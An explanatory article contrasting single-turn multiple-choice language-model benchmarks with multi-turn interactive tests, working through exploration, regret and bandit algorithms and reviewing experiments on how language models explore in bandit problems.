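# Multi-turn interactive tests of language models under uncertainty, compared with single-turn multiple-choice benchmarks

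## What the two kinds of test are

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text, and a benchmark is a standard test for comparing such programs. Most well-known benchmarks give every model the same questions, written beforehand, and a model's answer to one question has no effect on the next. In a single-turn multiple-choice benchmark, the model gets each question once, picks from a list of possible answers, and is marked right or wrong. In an interactive test, the model does something, a program responds, and the model continues from there, so what it sees on each later turn depends on what it did before.

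Both kinds of test usually give each model a single score, and people readily treat one score as a substitute for the other. Readers need to know what each score measures to judge whether a high score on fixed questions indicates how well a model gathers information and changes its approach.

### A multiple-choice question and its score

The best-known example is MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. It has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions from freely available sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing examination. One high-school mathematics question asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100. The options are (A) 75, (B) 76, (C) 22 and (D) 23. The answer is B because the list includes both 25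 and 100. Simply subtracting 25 from 100 gives A, which is one too few.

To score the item, Hendrycks and colleagues gave the model a line announcing multiple-choice questions on the subject, up to five solved examples, the question itself, and the word "Answer". A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, so the researchers took the most probable of the letters A, B, C and D as the model's choice and checked it against the key. (Current models usually write out some reasoning first, and software then extracts the chosen letter from the text.) They reported accuracy, the share of questions the model got right. Random guessing among four options scores 25%. GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model, reached 43.9%, and untrained people recruited online reached 34.5%. The researchers estimated expert accuracy at about 89.8%, partly by educated guess.

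Single-turn benchmarks use multiple choice because free text is hard to grade, whereas a letter either matches the answer key or doesn't. Such tests are cheap to run, easy to repeat, and can cover many topics. These advantages are hard to match with interactive tests.

Accuracy doesn't measure how sure the model was of its answers. Hendrycks and colleagues also checked GPT-3's calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They compared its average confidence in each subject with its accuracy there and found gaps of up to 24 percentage points. A fixed set of questions can therefore provide information about uncertainty if someone records the model's probabilities, though the headline score doesn't include it.

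### An interactive episode and its score

The Trust Game in *Interactive Benchmarks* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a compact example of a multi-turn interactive test. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2 points. If both defect, neither gets any. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 points and the other player loses 1. After each round, the match continues with a fixed probability, so neither player knows which round will be the last.

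Suppose the opponent plays Tit for Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. The model isn't told this. Four rounds might go as follows.

| Round | What the model has just seen | Model's action | Opponent's action | Model's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing yet | Cooperate | Cooperate | 2 |
| 2 | Both cooperated | Defect | Cooperate | 3 |
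| 3 | Only the model defected | Cooperate | Defect | −1 |
| 4 | Only the opponent defected | Cooperate | Cooperate | 2 |

The model earns 6 points, or 1.5 per round, and gains evidence that this opponent retaliates once and then forgives. Steady cooperation would have earned 2 per round, but the model could not have told Tit for Tat from an opponent that always cooperates, or from Grim Trigger, which cooperates until the other player first defects and then defects for the rest of the match. Against Grim Trigger, the same defection in round 2 would have ended cooperation for good.

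Yue and colleagues describe the general case as a series of rounds. In round *t*, the model chooses an action *a*ₜ based on the history of observations and actions so far (*o*₁, *a*₁, *o*₂, *a*₂, …, *o*ₜ), then receives the next observation, *o*ₜ₊₁. In a game, the model should maximise the expected sum of γᵗ⁻¹*r*ₜ over all rounds, where *r*ₜ is the reward in round *t* and γ is a number no greater than 1 that lets the tester give later rewards less weight. The formal difference between the two kinds of test is that *o*ₜ₊₁ depends on *a*ₜ in the Trust Game, while the next question in MMLU is the same whatever the model answered.

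The Trust Game is scored by average payoff per round, but many interactive tests have no running score. In the situation puzzles of Yue and colleagues, the model reads a short, odd story and has to find the hidden explanation. It has 20 rounds, and in each it can ask a judge a yes/no question or propose a solution. The researchers report the share of the 46 puzzles solved and the average number of rounds needed. The average covers only solved puzzles, so a low average doesn't necessarily mean a model did well. Kimi-k2, for example, needed the fewest rounds, 12.3, but solved few puzzles.

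The best of the six models, Gemini-3-flash, solved 14 of the puzzles (30.4%). All six scored 0% when they had to answer from the story alone. This result reflects the puzzles more than the models, because Yue and colleagues kept only stories that leave too much open to solve without asking questions.

### Basic terms

The *environment* is the program that receives the model's actions and returns observations and rewards. An *episode* is one complete run in an environment, from the first observation to the last action, such as a single game of cards.

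*Partial observability* means that the model sees only part of the environment's state and has to plan for the rest. In poker, another of the games that Yue and colleagues use, the model sees its own cards and the shared ones but not its opponents' hands.

*Exploration* is choosing an action for the information it brings, even if the immediate result may be worse, such as trying an unknown restaurant when a reliable favourite is around the corner. *Exploitation* is choosing the action that looks best on the evidence so far, such as taking the route to work that has usually been quickest. The same action can be either, depending on its purpose. The defection in round 2 above was exploration if it was meant to reveal how the opponent would react, and exploitation if it was meant to gain the third point. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), a report on a set of video-game-like tests, similarly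 distinguishes actions used to probe the rules from actions used to carry out a strategy. The tests score players by how many actions they take on each level compared with a human player.

The *interaction budget* is the number of actions or queries allowed in an episode. In twenty questions, for example, it is 20 questions. The budget determines how much exploration is worth, since a player with one guess left and no questions can't gather any more information before guessing.

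The *harness* is the software around a model that passes it observations, stores its notes or reasoning, and carries out its actions. A bad harness can lower a good model's score, so every score from an interactive test reflects the model and the harness together. Scale Labs, which publishes leaderboards of model tests, lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra twice on a test of computational drug-discovery work, at 68.7 with one harness and 65.4 with another. The margins of error overlap, so this difference could be chance.

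### Two meanings of "multi-turn"

Researchers use "multi-turn" in two senses. Often it just means a conversation with many messages. Yue and colleagues describe MT-Eval as a test of whether a model can recall earlier parts of a chat, expand on them, refine an answer and handle follow-up questions. Scale Labs also calls its test of spoken dialogue multi-turn. The difficulty there is largely in keeping track of a long exchange.

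"Multi-turn" can also mean that the model's actions determine what evidence it gets later. *LMRL Gym*, a set of eight tasks for training and testing language models, is multi-turn in this sense because its tasks call for actions that lead to better decisions several turns later. Three of the eight are dialogues, so conversations can qualify too. A test qualifies if different replies from the model would change the later messages. In twenty questions, for example, each question determines which fact the player gets next. A test whose messages are scripted in advance doesn't qualify, even if it has many turns. From here on, "multi-turn" has this meaning only.

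### From knowledge tests to agents and games

MMLU was created because earlier tests had become too easy. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that the top models passed human level on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks from 2018, about a year after its release, and that its harder successor, SuperGLUE, lasted little longer. MMLU then became too easy as well, and harder question sets followed. MMLU-Pro raised the number of options to ten, which cuts the expected score from blind guessing to 10%. GPQA asks graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer even with a search engine. Humanity's Last Exam collects 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge, some multiple-choice and some requiring a short exact answer.

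The older tests are usually described as saturated. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close together to separate statistically and are also near the benchmark's ceiling. Their index is exp(−*R*²), where *R* is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap, roughly the difference that chance alone would produce. The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the gap widens. Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more. The index measures only how close the scores are to each other, so a very hard test on which every model does equally badly would also score high.

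Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between 28 benchmarks with closed answers, such as multiple choice, and 31 with open ones. A benchmark's age and a small number of questions predicted saturation more consistently. Interactive tests can also saturate. Scale Labs lists three models above 99% on SWE-Bench Pro V2 Full, where models work as agents repairing real software.

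In late 2026 the main question sets stand at different points:

- **MMLU-Pro.** The top score on Artificial Analysis' *MMLU-Pro Benchmark*, a page kept by a company that tests models independently, is 89.8%. It belongs to Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a model from late 2025, which suggests that the company no longer runs the test on new models.
- **GPQA Diamond.** This is the hardest part of GPQA, with 198 questions. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* has GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, against 65% for experts with doctorates. Gemini 3.8 Flash is one percentage point behind, which amounts to two questions. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped the test from its overall index as saturated.
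- **Humanity's Last Exam.** It still has room, with Claude Opus 5.5 on top at 61.4% according to Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark*.

If a saturated benchmark is valid, scores near the ceiling can mean that models have mastered the task, as Akhtar and colleagues point out. But asking each question only once can miss lapses. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, grouped in fours. The top five models got 96% to 98% right when asked once, but averaged 85.8% when a group counted only if the model succeeded consistently across repeats and close variants. Most of the remaining errors concerned pictures.

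Transcripts from a saturated test can also hold information that its scores don't. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a language model compared pairs of transcripts, all of them correct solutions to easy items. The researchers used those comparisons to predict how well the models that wrote them would do on harder items, with about a fifth of the error they got from the saturated scores alone. The method did badly on the first reasoning models of early 2025, whose way of working was new to the judging model.

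From 2023, many researchers changed the kind of task instead of writing harder questions. InterCode, AgentBench and SWE-bench had models run commands or repair software. Other groups turned guessing games and puzzles into tests. The mix of tests in general use has also shifted. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced a version of its index that gives 60% of the weight to agent tasks such as terminal work and coding, and 10% to a refined, 1,000-question version of Humanity's Last Exam.

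Interactive agent tasks of this sort mix many skills. When a model fails to repair a program, the score alone isn't enough to determine whether it looked in the wrong places or found the fault and wrote bad code. Researchers who want to study exploration itself mostly use simpler or stranger environments. In a *multi-armed bandit*, the model repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards and sees only the reward of the option it chose. The usual score is regret, the reward lost by not choosing the best option every time. On a *grid map*, the model moves square by square through a partly visible layout, looking for a goal. *Minecraft*, a video game of digging and building, and *text worlds*, which describe places and objects in words, offer many more actions, and goals that take many steps to reach. *Hidden-rule games*, such as ARC-AGI-3, come without instructions, so the model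 has to learn what its moves do by trying them.

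## What a one-shot question cannot measure in principle

A one-shot question gives every model the same evidence and checks the answer. In an interactive test, a model's early choices determine what evidence it has later, so two models that interpret evidence equally well can end up with very different scores. Researchers have developed most of the theory using bandit problems, where simple arithmetic can show the difference.

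### Answers and policies

A benchmark of fixed questions scores answers, whereas an interactive test scores a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every possible history of observations and actions. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) writes a policy's score on a task as E[*r*(*h*)], where *h* is a complete episode, *r*(*h*) is the score at its end, and E is the average over the episodes that the policy itself produces.

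Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the probability of an episode as a product of alternating factors: the probability that the policy picks a certain first action, the probability that the environment responds in a certain way, the probability that the policy picks a certain second action, and so on. Changing the policy's first action therefore changes the odds of every later situation, and a model may never reach situations it would handle very well.

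Medicine has the same problem. A doctor sees how a patient responds to the treatment given, but not how the patient would have responded to another. Foster and Rakhlin (2023) point out in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* that the doctor's prescriptions therefore shape the data available for judging the treatments.

### When the worse-looking option is worth trying

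Suppose a player can choose between two arms. Arm A always pays 0.6. Arm B pays a fixed amount that is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, and the player doesn't know which.

If there is only one round, A is the right choice because it yields 0.6, while B yields 0.5 on average. With ten rounds, choosing A throughout earns 6.0. The player could instead try B once and then keep whichever arm is better. The first round then earns 0.5 on average, and the other nine earn 8.1 if B turns out to yield 0.9, or 5.4 if the player switches to A. The expected total is 0.5 + 0.5 × (8.1 + 5.4) = 7.25.

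In a game of *T* rounds, trying B first lowers the expected reward in the first round by 0.1. In each of the remaining *T* − 1 rounds, the player then has an even chance of getting 0.3 more than A's reward, which adds 0.15 on average. The expected net gain is therefore 0.15(*T* − 1) − 0.1, which is −0.1 for one round, 0.05 for two, 1.25 for ten and 14.75 for a hundred. The 0.15 per remaining round is the value of the information, which exists only because the player can still act on it, so trying B in the last round of ten would lose 0.1 on average.

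Exploration isn't always right, even in a long game. If the chance that B is the good arm is *p*, trying it lowers the expected reward by 0.5 − 0.8*p* in the first round and raises it by 0.3*p* in each later one. Over ten rounds, trying B is worthwhile only if *p* is above 1/7. The right choice depends on how likely B is to be better, by how much, and how many rounds remain.

Suppose a tester asks ten times which arm has the higher expected payoff, and never reports what either arm paid. The right answer is A every time. A model that always chose the arm with the higher expected payoff would get full marks, but in the ten-round game it would earn 6.0, which is 1.25 less than it could have. The questions are a valid test of whether a model can compare expected payoffs, but they don't test whether it can judge when finding out more is worth a lower expected payoff in the current round.

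### Regret and three rules for choosing

Written as a formula, a policy's *regret* over T rounds is:

R_T = Tμ* − E[Σ μ(a_t)]

In this formula, μ* is the best arm's average reward, μ(a_t) is the average reward of the arm chosen in round t, and the sum runs over all T rounds. In *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, Slivkins (2019) explains that comparing a policy with the best arm helps because some bandit problems offer higher rewards than others, so raw totals don't compare well across problems. Each choice of a worse arm adds that arm's *gap* to the regret, which is the difference between its average reward and the best arm's.

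In the ten-round example, choosing A throughout has a regret of 3 if B pays 0.9 and 0 if B pays 0.1, which averages 1.5. Trying B first has a regret of 0 if B pays 0.9 and 0.5 if B pays 0.1, which averages 0.25. Even the best policy has some regret on average, since the only way to find out what B pays is to try it.

Over a long run, the growth rate of regret matters most. If regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T, the policy keeps losing the same amount per round and never gets closer to the best arm. If it grows more slowly than T, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

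The greedy rule tries each arm once and then always chooses the arm with the best average reward so far. Suppose two arms give a reward of 1 or 0, with success rates of 0.6 and 0.4. The probability that the better arm fails on its first pull and the worse arm succeeds on its first pull is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The better arm then has an average of 0, while the worse arm's one success keeps its average above 0 however often it fails later. Greedy therefore never returns to the better arm, and for the rest of the game it gets an average of 0.2 less per round than the better arm would give.

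The true risk is higher than 16%, because greedy can also get stuck on the worse arm after a tie. Both first pulls fail with probability 0.24. If greedy breaks ties by flipping a coin, it then chooses the first arm to succeed on every later pull, and that is the worse arm 40% of the time. This adds 9.6 percentage points to the risk.

A longer game doesn't help, because greedy gets no new evidence about the arm it has dropped. Foster and Rakhlin trace the failure to this partial feedback. If the player saw every arm's reward in each round, the greedy rule would work well. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, simulated greedy 1,000 times on a similar problem, with one arm at 0.6 and four at 0.4. In 48% of the runs, greedy never chose the best arm in the last 50 of 100 rounds.

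*Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) and *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (2020) both find that a greedy algorithm can do well when there are very many arms. Unlucky early rewards may lead it to abandon some good arms, but others remain, and it switches to them when the average reward of its current arm falls below theirs. A good score on such a problem is therefore weak evidence of deliberate exploration.

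A simple fix is ε-greedy, which picks a random arm in a small fraction ε of rounds and otherwise follows the greedy rule. This guarantees that every arm gets more tries, but it wastes some of them on arms that are clearly bad. Foster and Rakhlin show that with a well-chosen ε, regret grows roughly as T to the power 2/3.

The **upper confidence bound (UCB)** rule adds a bonus to each arm's average reward, larger for arms with fewer pulls, and chooses the arm with the highest total. *Branching Time Active Inference* (2021) sets out a common version, UCB1, in which the total for arm *i* is its average reward plus √(2 ln *n* / *n*ᵢ), where *n* is the number of pulls so far across all arms and *n*ᵢ is the number of pulls of arm *i*.

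Take the same unlucky start that traps greedy, and suppose that the worse arm succeeds again on its second pull and fails on its third:

| Round | Better arm's record | Better arm's total | Worse arm's record | Worse arm's total | UCB1 chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 of 1 | 0 + 1.18 = 1.18 | 1 of 1 | 1 + 1.18 = 2.18 | Worse arm |
| 4 | 0 of 1 | 0 + 1.48 = 1.48 | 2 of 2 | 1 + 1.05 = 2.05 | Worse arm |
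| 5 | 0 of 1 | 0 + 1.67 = 1.67 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 + 0.96 = 1.63 | Better arm |

In round 5, UCB1 returns to the better arm even though that arm has never produced a reward. If the worse arm had succeeded every time, UCB1 would still have returned to the better arm in round 7. An arm's bonus keeps growing with ln *n* while it goes unpulled, so, as *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) points out, UCB1 would pull even a bad arm infinitely often in an endless game. But those pulls become so rare that regret on any fixed problem grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, which is as slow as possible for a rule that performs well across problems.

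Foster and Rakhlin also show that, for every problem with a given number of arms, UCB's regret grows at most roughly as the square root of T. If a game is 100 times as long, the upper limit on regret is about 10 times as high for UCB and about 22 times as high for ε-greedy. Greedy's regret can be 100 times as high.

In Thompson sampling, the player keeps a probability distribution over each arm's success rate, draws one random value from each distribution, and chooses the arm with the highest value. For rewards of 1 or 0, *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) starts each arm at Beta(1, 1), which treats all success rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Each success adds one to the first number, and each failure adds one to the second. The mean of Beta(α, β) is α/(α + β), and the distribution narrows as the numbers grow.

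After the unlucky start, the better arm has Beta(1, 2) and the worse arm Beta(2, 1). The better arm gets the higher draw with probability 1/6, so Thompson sampling may well return to it soon. If the worse arm goes on to reach four successes in ten pulls while the better arm is not pulled, that probability rises to 36%. In Krishnamurthy and colleagues' simulations, Thompson sampling never chose the best arm in the second half of the game in 1% of runs, and UCB never did in 2%.

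Thompson sampling also avoids pointless exploration. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) describes a three-armed case in which it would choose the arms with probabilities of about 82%, 0% and 18%. The 18% arm might still be the best. The player would learn nothing useful from pulling the 0% arm again, because it has practically no chance of being the best.

Neither UCB nor Thompson sampling works out the best possible policy. Murphy describes how to do that for arms whose reward is 1 or 0. The player lists every tally of each arm's successes and failures the game could produce, then works backwards from the last round to find the best choice for each tally. With five arms and 100 rounds, there are about 47 trillion tallies. The A-and-B game is small enough to solve by hand because a single pull of B removes all the uncertainty.

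### Chance and ignorance

A player can be unsure of the next reward because it depends on chance, like the toss of a fair coin, which stays unpredictable however often someone tosses it. The player can also be unsure because they haven't tried arm B yet and don't know what reward it gives. Exploration can reduce only the second kind of uncertainty.

A single prediction may not show which kind of uncertainty an agent has. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two agents predict the tosses of a coin. One believes that the coin lands heads with probability 2/3 on each toss. The other believes that the coin either always lands heads, with probability 2/3, or always lands tails. Both give tails a probability of 1/3 on the next toss, but the first agent gives two tails in a row a probability of 1/9, and the second gives it 1/3. After seeing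 one toss, the second agent would be certain of every later toss, while the first agent's predictions would not change.

Wen and colleagues then turn the example into a bandit problem. All arms but one are known to return 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The remaining arm returns either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the two are equally likely. The best policy is to try that arm first. Yet every arm has a 50% chance of returning 1 in the next round, so an agent that goes only by these one-step probabilities can find the unusual arm only by luck, even if its probabilities are perfect. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) reports that such an agent's regret grows with the number of arms, while exact Thompson sampling keeps regret below a fixed limit however many arms there are.

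This is why good calibration doesn't imply good exploration. In the A-and-B game, a model might give a 50% chance that B pays 0.9, which is perfectly calibrated, and still choose A ten times, earning 6.0 on average. An overconfident model that put the chance at 80% would try B first and earn 7.25 on average if it then kept the better arm. Calibration still matters, because a model that put the chance below 1/7 would estimate that trying B earns less than staying with A. But a calibration score compares a model's confidence with the evidence it already has, so a model can score well without ever seeking more. Tracking confidence over a whole episode gives a fuller picture.

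Wen and colleagues also prove that if an agent can accurately predict long sequences of rewards for all the arms together, a version of Thompson sampling that uses those predictions has close to the best possible regret. This is encouraging for one-shot questions, because a tester could use them to check such predictions, for example by asking how likely an arm is to give a reward twice in a row. However, in the proof, a separate algorithm chooses the arms, and the predictions must be accurate after every round it plays.

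### One-shot questions with a written history

A good objection to this is that a policy maps histories to actions, so a tester can write out a history, state how many rounds remain, and ask for the next action. For example, a one-shot question could be "You know that A yields 0.6 and that B yields 0.9 or 0.1 with equal odds. Ten rounds remain. Which arm do you choose?" The right answer is B. With one such question for every possible history, the tester would know the model's whole policy and could calculate its interactive score without playing a game.

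A one-shot question can test any individual decision, but the tester has to choose which history to show the model. With five arms that pay 1 or 0, each round has ten possible outcomes, so there are 10³⁰ possible histories of 30 rounds. The tester can use only a few of these, whereas in an interactive test the histories come from the model's own play.

Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, used written histories to study exploitation on its own. Their simplest puzzles list an equal number of past rewards for each of five arms, and the correct answer is the arm with the highest average. These puzzles test whether a model can extract the right numbers from a long list and compare them, which any good policy needs. GPT-5-mini got all of them right, but by design the greedy rule would too. The exploration is already in the history, which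 gives the same number of rewards for every arm.

With written histories, every model sees the same evidence, so a wrong answer points to a problem in using the evidence rather than in collecting it. Written histories also take far fewer queries. Testing a model on 50 of them takes 50 queries, while 20 games of 100 rounds take 2,000.

A model can score well on questions about written histories even when its policy is poor. Suppose an ideal player plays ten-round games with two arms, A and B, and tries B first. A tester shows a model the history before each round and asks which arm to choose. A model that never tries an unknown arm gets the opening question wrong and the other nine right, because by then the history shows what B pays. It scores 90%, but when it plays for itself, it never finds out what B pays and earns 6.0. Another model opens with B and then picks the wrong arm in just one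 later round. It also scores 90%, but it earns 6.85 on average. The tester could give the opening question more weight, but would first have to know which decisions matter most. In a complicated environment, working that out may be as hard as solving the task.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues tried the written-history approach on a bandit problem. They took 50 histories of 30 rounds from each of three sources: random play, UCB and Thompson sampling. They then gave each history to GPT-3.5, under several prompts, and to UCB and Thompson sampling, to get each one's next choice. They recorded how often each chose the arm with the best average and how often the arm with the fewest pulls.

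The results depended on which policy had produced the history. UCB chose the least-tried arm in 46% of the histories from random play, but in only 9% of those from its own play. Two of the prompts that led to failure in full games gave single-choice figures within the range of UCB and Thompson sampling. GPT-3.5 is an old model and the two measures are crude. Questions with a calculated best answer might have revealed the problem. Still, the experiment shows how a policy can look normal in single choices and fail over a whole game.

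The effects of errors can also add up over a task. If a task has 50 steps, any error is fatal, and a model gets each step right 98% of the time independently, it completes the task only 36% of the time. In many tasks, errors do less harm. One needless pull of the arm with the 0.4 success rate lowers the expected number of successes by only 0.2, and a good policy recovers at once. How serious an error is depends on where it leads and whether the model can recover. Questions that supply a written history don't test this, because each new question puts the model back in a position that the tester chose.

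Finally, a written history stops where the tester ended it, which usually implies that the model has enough evidence to answer. In many tasks, the model has to judge this for itself. In a two-armed bandit with success rates of 0.6 and 0.4, 30 pulls of each arm would put the better arm ahead more than nine times in ten, but each pull of the worse arm loses an average of 0.2 successes. How long to keep comparing the arms depends on the results so far and the number of rounds left. A tester can offer "gather more evidence" as an answer, but this tests the decision at only one moment. In a full episode, the model has to decide again after every observation, and if it stops too early, it never gets the evidence that would have changed its answer. Some interactive tests don't measure this either. In Tajwar and colleagues' bandit task, the model gets a fixed number of pulls and then has to name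 the best arm.

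## Experiments with bandit problems

Most bandit experiments on language models build on a design from early 2024, when Krishnamurthy and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 play for up to 500 rounds. In an earlier test with two arms, GPT-3.5 had played slightly worse than the greedy rule, but the games were too short to tell greedy play from good exploration. All these models are long out of date, but the 2024 study still matters because researchers continue to use its measures of failure and later experiments took up the questions it left open.

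### GPT-4 on five arms

The main problem has five arms, each of which gives a reward of 1 or 0. The best arm gives a 1 with probability 0.6, and the other four with probability 0.4. A game lasts 100 rounds. In each round, the model gets a prompt with the problem description, the number of rounds and the history so far, and then chooses an arm.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues varied five features of the prompt:

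- the story (buttons to press, or adverts to show to users)
- whether the prompt hints at the need to balance exploration and exploitation
- the history (a raw list of rounds, or a summary with each arm's number of pulls and average reward)
- the answer (a single arm, or a probability for each arm)
- whether the model may write out its reasoning first

With two options for each, there are 32 prompt designs. GPT-4 was slow and expensive at the time, so it played the main problem under only ten configurations, with ten runs of each.

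The most basic prompt presents the arms as buttons, includes the raw history but no hint, and requires a single arm as the answer, with no reasoning. With this prompt, GPT-4 often settled on one arm early. In a longer version with 20 runs of 500 rounds each, over 60% of the runs had GPT-4 choosing the best arm only a few times and then never again.

At 100 rounds, this problem didn't show up in the rewards. Krishnamurthy and colleagues rescaled them so that 0 is the average reward from a worse arm and 1 is the average from the best arm. GPT-4 with the basic prompt had a median of 0.63, ahead of UCB (0.55) and Thompson sampling (0.47). Luck is part of the reason. Over 100 rounds, the best arm yields 60 successes on average and a worse arm 40, but chance typically moves a single run's total by about 5. The difference between 0.63 and 0.47 is only about 3 successes, which could easily be chance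 with ten runs.

The other reason is that GPT-4's runs fell into two groups. In some, it happened to settle on the best arm almost at once and did better than a careful player, who keeps using rounds to check the other arms. In the rest, it hardly ever chose the best arm. Over 100 rounds the lucky runs made up for the unlucky ones, but over 500 rounds GPT-4's reward fell well behind.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore used two more direct measures of failure. One is the share of runs with a *suffix failure* from the halfway point. A run has a suffix failure from a given round if the player never chooses the best arm from that round on. This suggests that the player would keep missing the best arm if the game continued, as can happen with the greedy rule.

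Their measure of *near-uniform choice* is the least-chosen arm's share of the rounds, averaged over runs and multiplied by the number of arms. A player who pulls all arms equally often scores 1, and a player who ignores at least one arm in every run scores 0. A good player's score falls during the game as the player gives up on bad arms. Testers need both measures because a player choosing at random would almost never have a suffix failure, while a player stuck on one arm would have a low near-uniform score, as a good player does.

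| Player (100 rounds) | Median reward, rescaled | Runs with a suffix failure | Near-uniform choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 0.47 | 1% | 0.28 |
| UCB | 0.55 | 2% | 0.18 |
| Greedy | 0.40 | 48% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 0.63 | 50% | 0.03 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt, answering with probabilities | 0.33 | 0% | 0.41 |
| GPT-4, hint, summary and reasoning | 0.68 | 30% | 0.09 |
| GPT-4, the same with a reminder to reason | 0.47 | 0% | 0.33 |

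Only the configuration in the last row, which combined the hint to explore, the summarised history and step-by-step reasoning, avoided both kinds of failure. The request for reasoning was repeated at the end of the prompt because GPT-4 often skipped the reasoning otherwise. This configuration would have looked worse than the basic prompt if judged by reward alone.

The successful configuration also did well in 40 longer runs of 200 rounds, with suffix failures in 3% of them, compared with 12% when the model was given a raw history instead of the summary. Krishnamurthy and colleagues concluded that the summary was important, but the difference is between about one run and five, which could be chance. On an easier problem, with four arms and a gap of 0.5, most GPT-4 configurations had no suffix failures, even though they played almost greedily.

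Later papers have used the same approach. *DORA Explorer* (2026) reports suffix failures on bandit problems. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) compared prompts that state only a general goal with prompts that tell the model to explore. Models given only the general goal often committed early to worse arms.

### Exploring and exploiting tested separately

A player who ends up on the wrong arm may have tried too few arms or may have misread the results. Harris and Slivkins tested exploring and interpreting results separately. GPT-5-mini perfectly solved simple puzzles based on a written history, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on them as the history got longer and the top two arms got closer in reward. This partly explains why the older models failed with raw histories in full games, and suggests that newer models need a summary of the history less.

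Harris and Slivkins then studied *contextual bandits*, in which the player sees some information before each choice and the best arm depends on it. A doctor faces this kind of problem when choosing a treatment after seeing a patient's age and blood pressure. The model got a history of contexts and rewards, then a new context, and had to choose the best arm for it.

The experiments compared the models with linear regression, a textbook method that predicts each arm's reward as a weighted sum of the numbers in the context. Regression beat every model, including GPT-5.2. This is unsurprising when the rewards follow such a sum, but regression also won on puzzles where the contexts were objects in a room, described in words, and the rewards did not follow a weighted sum. It got 70% of those puzzles right, well ahead of GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o. Letting models run Python code had mixed effects. GPT-4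 with Python did better than GPT-5.2 on a numerical puzzle, but GPT-4o with Python had the worst results on the puzzles described in words.

To test exploration, Harris and Slivkins gave a model a large set of possible arms and asked it to propose a short list, on which UCB1 then played 1,000 rounds. In one task, the arms were 1,682 films and the rewards came from one user's ratings. UCB1 earned about 735 points on average with lists of ten films from Mistral-7B, a small open model, compared with 570 for ten random films. With lists of 19 films, it earned 675 points using Mistral-7B's choices and 617 using one random film from each genre.

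In another task, GPT-4o read the abstract of a research paper and proposed titles for it. Titles closer in meaning to the real one received higher rewards. In six fields of physics, the reward per round was between 0.68 and 0.83 for lists of five GPT-4o titles, and between 0.39 and 0.52 for similar titles taken from other papers.

These results are consistent with GPT-4's failures on five arms, because "exploring" means something different here. The models used what they knew about films and physics to guess which options might be good, while UCB1 alone decided when to try another option and when to stick with the current one. Such knowledge helps only if the names of the arms give clues about their rewards, which button colours don't.

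### Feedback in words

In *TextBandit*, Lim, Damerla and colleagues (2025) replaced numerical rewards with sentences such as "you earned a token". Four small open models, with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters, chose among two to five slot machines without writing out any reasoning. Each test had 500 runs of 25 rounds. In the two-machine version, machine 1 gave a reward 30% of the time and machine 2 gave one 65% of the time. Qwen3-4B chose machine 2 in 89.2% of rounds, and the other three models did so in 25% to 37%. Lim and colleagues compared the 89.2% with 51.1% for Thompson sampling and concluded that Qwen3-4B had beaten the standard algorithms.

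That comparison is almost certainly wrong. The reported figure for random choice is 31.8%, but a random player would choose the better of two machines half the time. The average of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 is 32.1%, so the figures for the algorithms appear to be averages over the versions with two, three, four and five machines. Qwen3-4B's average over all versions was 44.6%, below both Thompson sampling and UCB (47.6%).

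With five machines, Qwen3-4B chose the best one only 6.5% of the time, compared with 20% for random choice. This suggests a fixed preference for certain machine numbers. In the two-machine test, the better machine was always number 2, so a model biased toward that number would have appeared to learn very well. Testers can guard against this by shuffling the machines in each run.

### Labels that help and labels that mislead

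UCB and Thompson sampling use only the rewards, so the arms' names don't affect them, but a language model also receives the names as input. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tests how much the names matter on a very easy problem. Each game lasts ten rounds and has three arms, which pay 75, 50 and 25. In the main version, each arm always pays the same amount, so a single pull shows exactly what it pays.

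The arms had one of four kinds of label:

- **random strings**, such as "f4tjo5"
- **rank labels**, such as "Highest Reward" and "Lowest Reward"
- **words of praise or criticism**, such as "excellent" and "awful"
- **world-knowledge labels**, whose value the model could work out from general knowledge, such as "Productive Grassland" and "Arid Desert"

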